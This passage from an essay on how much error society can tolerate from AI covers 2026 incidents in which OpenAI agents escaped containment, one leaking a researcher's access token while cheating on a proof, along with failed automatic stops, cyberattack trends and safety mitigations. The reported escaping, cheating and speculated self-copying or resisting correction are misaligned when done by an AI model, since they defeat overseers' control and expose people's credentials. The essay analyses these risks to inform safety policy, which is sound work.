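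The worrying interpretation is that the incidents were mild because of what the agents were trying to do, and that containment contributed little. The agent that escaped in September was seeking help with a research question. Another published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof. An agent trying to hide or copy itself elsewhere could have spent two and a half hours doing so.

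The September escape also came after a month of work on preventing escapes. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case (the argument that the run was safe enough to continue) assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but an alert is of limited use if nothing then stops the run.

Two failures in one incident matter because safety engineers rely on barriers failing separately. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers to do serious harm, and each fails independently one time in 10. Only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A company whose agents made 100 attempts a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of serious harm that year, but at 1,000 attempts the chance would be about 63 per cent. The risk grows as companies run more agents, even if the barriers stay just as good. It grows faster if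 a model clever enough to beat one barrier can usually beat the next.

Both readings fit the facts because they concern different questions. The incidents are good evidence that people can recover from the mistakes of agents that don't resist correction. They provide very little evidence about agents that do resist, since a manual stop was enough in September. They also give some reason to doubt that a developer will know how little room for error it has. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

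Whether a company pauses in the future will depend partly on its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that it did not need one as long as its own safeguards held. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that stops for two weeks loses ground to any competitor that continues, so the industry may be less willing to stop than OpenAI's record suggests.

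### Cyberattacks that society has absorbed so far

Cybersecurity gives better evidence about how much error is tolerable than a few escaped agents do, because attackers already use AI on a large scale. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month, but it is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI.

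The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This includes installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and limiting what each account can reach. The finding supports Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected strong defences to prevent much of the harm from misuse.

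However, many organisations do not follow that advice. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, because some hospitals had not installed the update. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. AI can help fix insecure software, but a small clinic also needs somebody to install the update.

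Finding software flaws is now much easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and another 4,866 that it had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were fixed. That share should rise, since some reports were recent, but volunteers maintain much of the world's software in their spare time, and AI doesn't free up their time unless they can trust it to write the fixes.

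Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed small, near 1.4 per cent. A steady share of a larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would exploit about 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

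Society has absorbed the increase insofar as banks, hospitals and power grids generally keep working, but the people whose data criminals stole have suffered an irreversible loss. OpenAI thinks defenders currently have a temporary advantage, a "defender's window". If it is right, the record so far comes from unusually favourable conditions, and the backlog of unfixed flaws will matter more once everyone has equally capable models.

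### Whether a limited disaster would prompt good policy

Some people who doubt that governments will act in time hope that a limited disaster will frighten them into acting. Watney gives examples of disasters that led to rapid change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States passed the PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. It wrote most of its modern biosecurity rules soon after somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists that autumn. Watney leaves open whether the security reforms were good.

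The anthrax case shows how a response can be misdirected. After the letters, the government spent heavily on defence against biological attack, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at one of the Army's own biodefence laboratories had sent the letters. The response therefore gave more people the kind of access that, by the FBI's account, had made the attack possible.

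An earlier American disaster led to a much better law. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it for safety first. Officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The cause was plain, the missing rule was obvious, and Congress had been considering a drug bill since 1933.

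Nuclear policy has been too slow at some times and too cautious at others. Watney notes that governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, while later caution made nuclear power plants almost impossible to build in the United States for a generation. On at least two occasions, avoiding a nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. The public learned of both only after the Cold War, so neither could prompt reform at the time.

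A large disaster doesn't guarantee a lasting response either. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress funded only a small part of the plan, even though Covid-19 was still killing Americans.

These selected cases cannot show how often disasters lead to good policy. But they suggest that a disaster draws attention, while the quality of the response depends on whether people understand the cause and already have a suitable proposal. With AI, people may not understand the cause. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, legislators would probably tighten cybersecurity, which would be sensible but do little about a system that resists its developers.

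The 2026 incidents tested the same hope on a small scale. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, but President Trump said after the September summit with China that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. A worse incident might have changed his mind, but that is a poor basis for planning, because nobody can ensure that a disaster will be both severe enough to persuade a government and mild enough to survive.

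### Ways to tolerate more error

Governments and companies can take steps in advance to limit the harm from mistakes. Staged release does this by exposing a few people to a fault before it reaches everyone. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a trial with 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. A developer would therefore want several stages, with enough time between them to notice problems, and would publish the weights last, if at all.

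A shutdown system needs regular tests because otherwise people may not discover that it doesn't work until they need it. OpenAI had an automatic stop in September, and it failed. Control Room is usefully designed to stop models when it breaks down, much like a train brake that comes on when the air pressure drops. Each false alarm wastes some research time. Such a system also works only on computers it is connected to, so it offers no protection against a published model or one that has copied itself elsewhere.

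Backups make some otherwise permanent losses temporary. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and destroyed nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Maersk used it to rebuild its network, installing 4,000 servers in about ten days. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have protected the data without relying on luck. Backups help less when confidential data is stolen, because restoring a hospital's records does not remove the thief's copy.

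Watney borrows an analogy from the scientist Michael Nielsen. Cities became safer from fire mostly through building codes, better materials, alarms, insurance and professional fire brigades, and much less through safer matches. For AI, Watney suggests a public laboratory that would use large amounts of computing power to test, under careful control, how dangerous the best models can be. Defenders would then have more time to prepare before others had similar models. An independent body could also investigate accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft.

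Developers could also write down what each safety argument assumes. OpenAI knew which assumption had failed in September because its safety case had stated it. During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that included the investigation of incidents, but it acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft designer can usually test a part beyond the load it will bear in service, but AI developers can't yet do the equivalent for a model that may behave differently once it can resist them.
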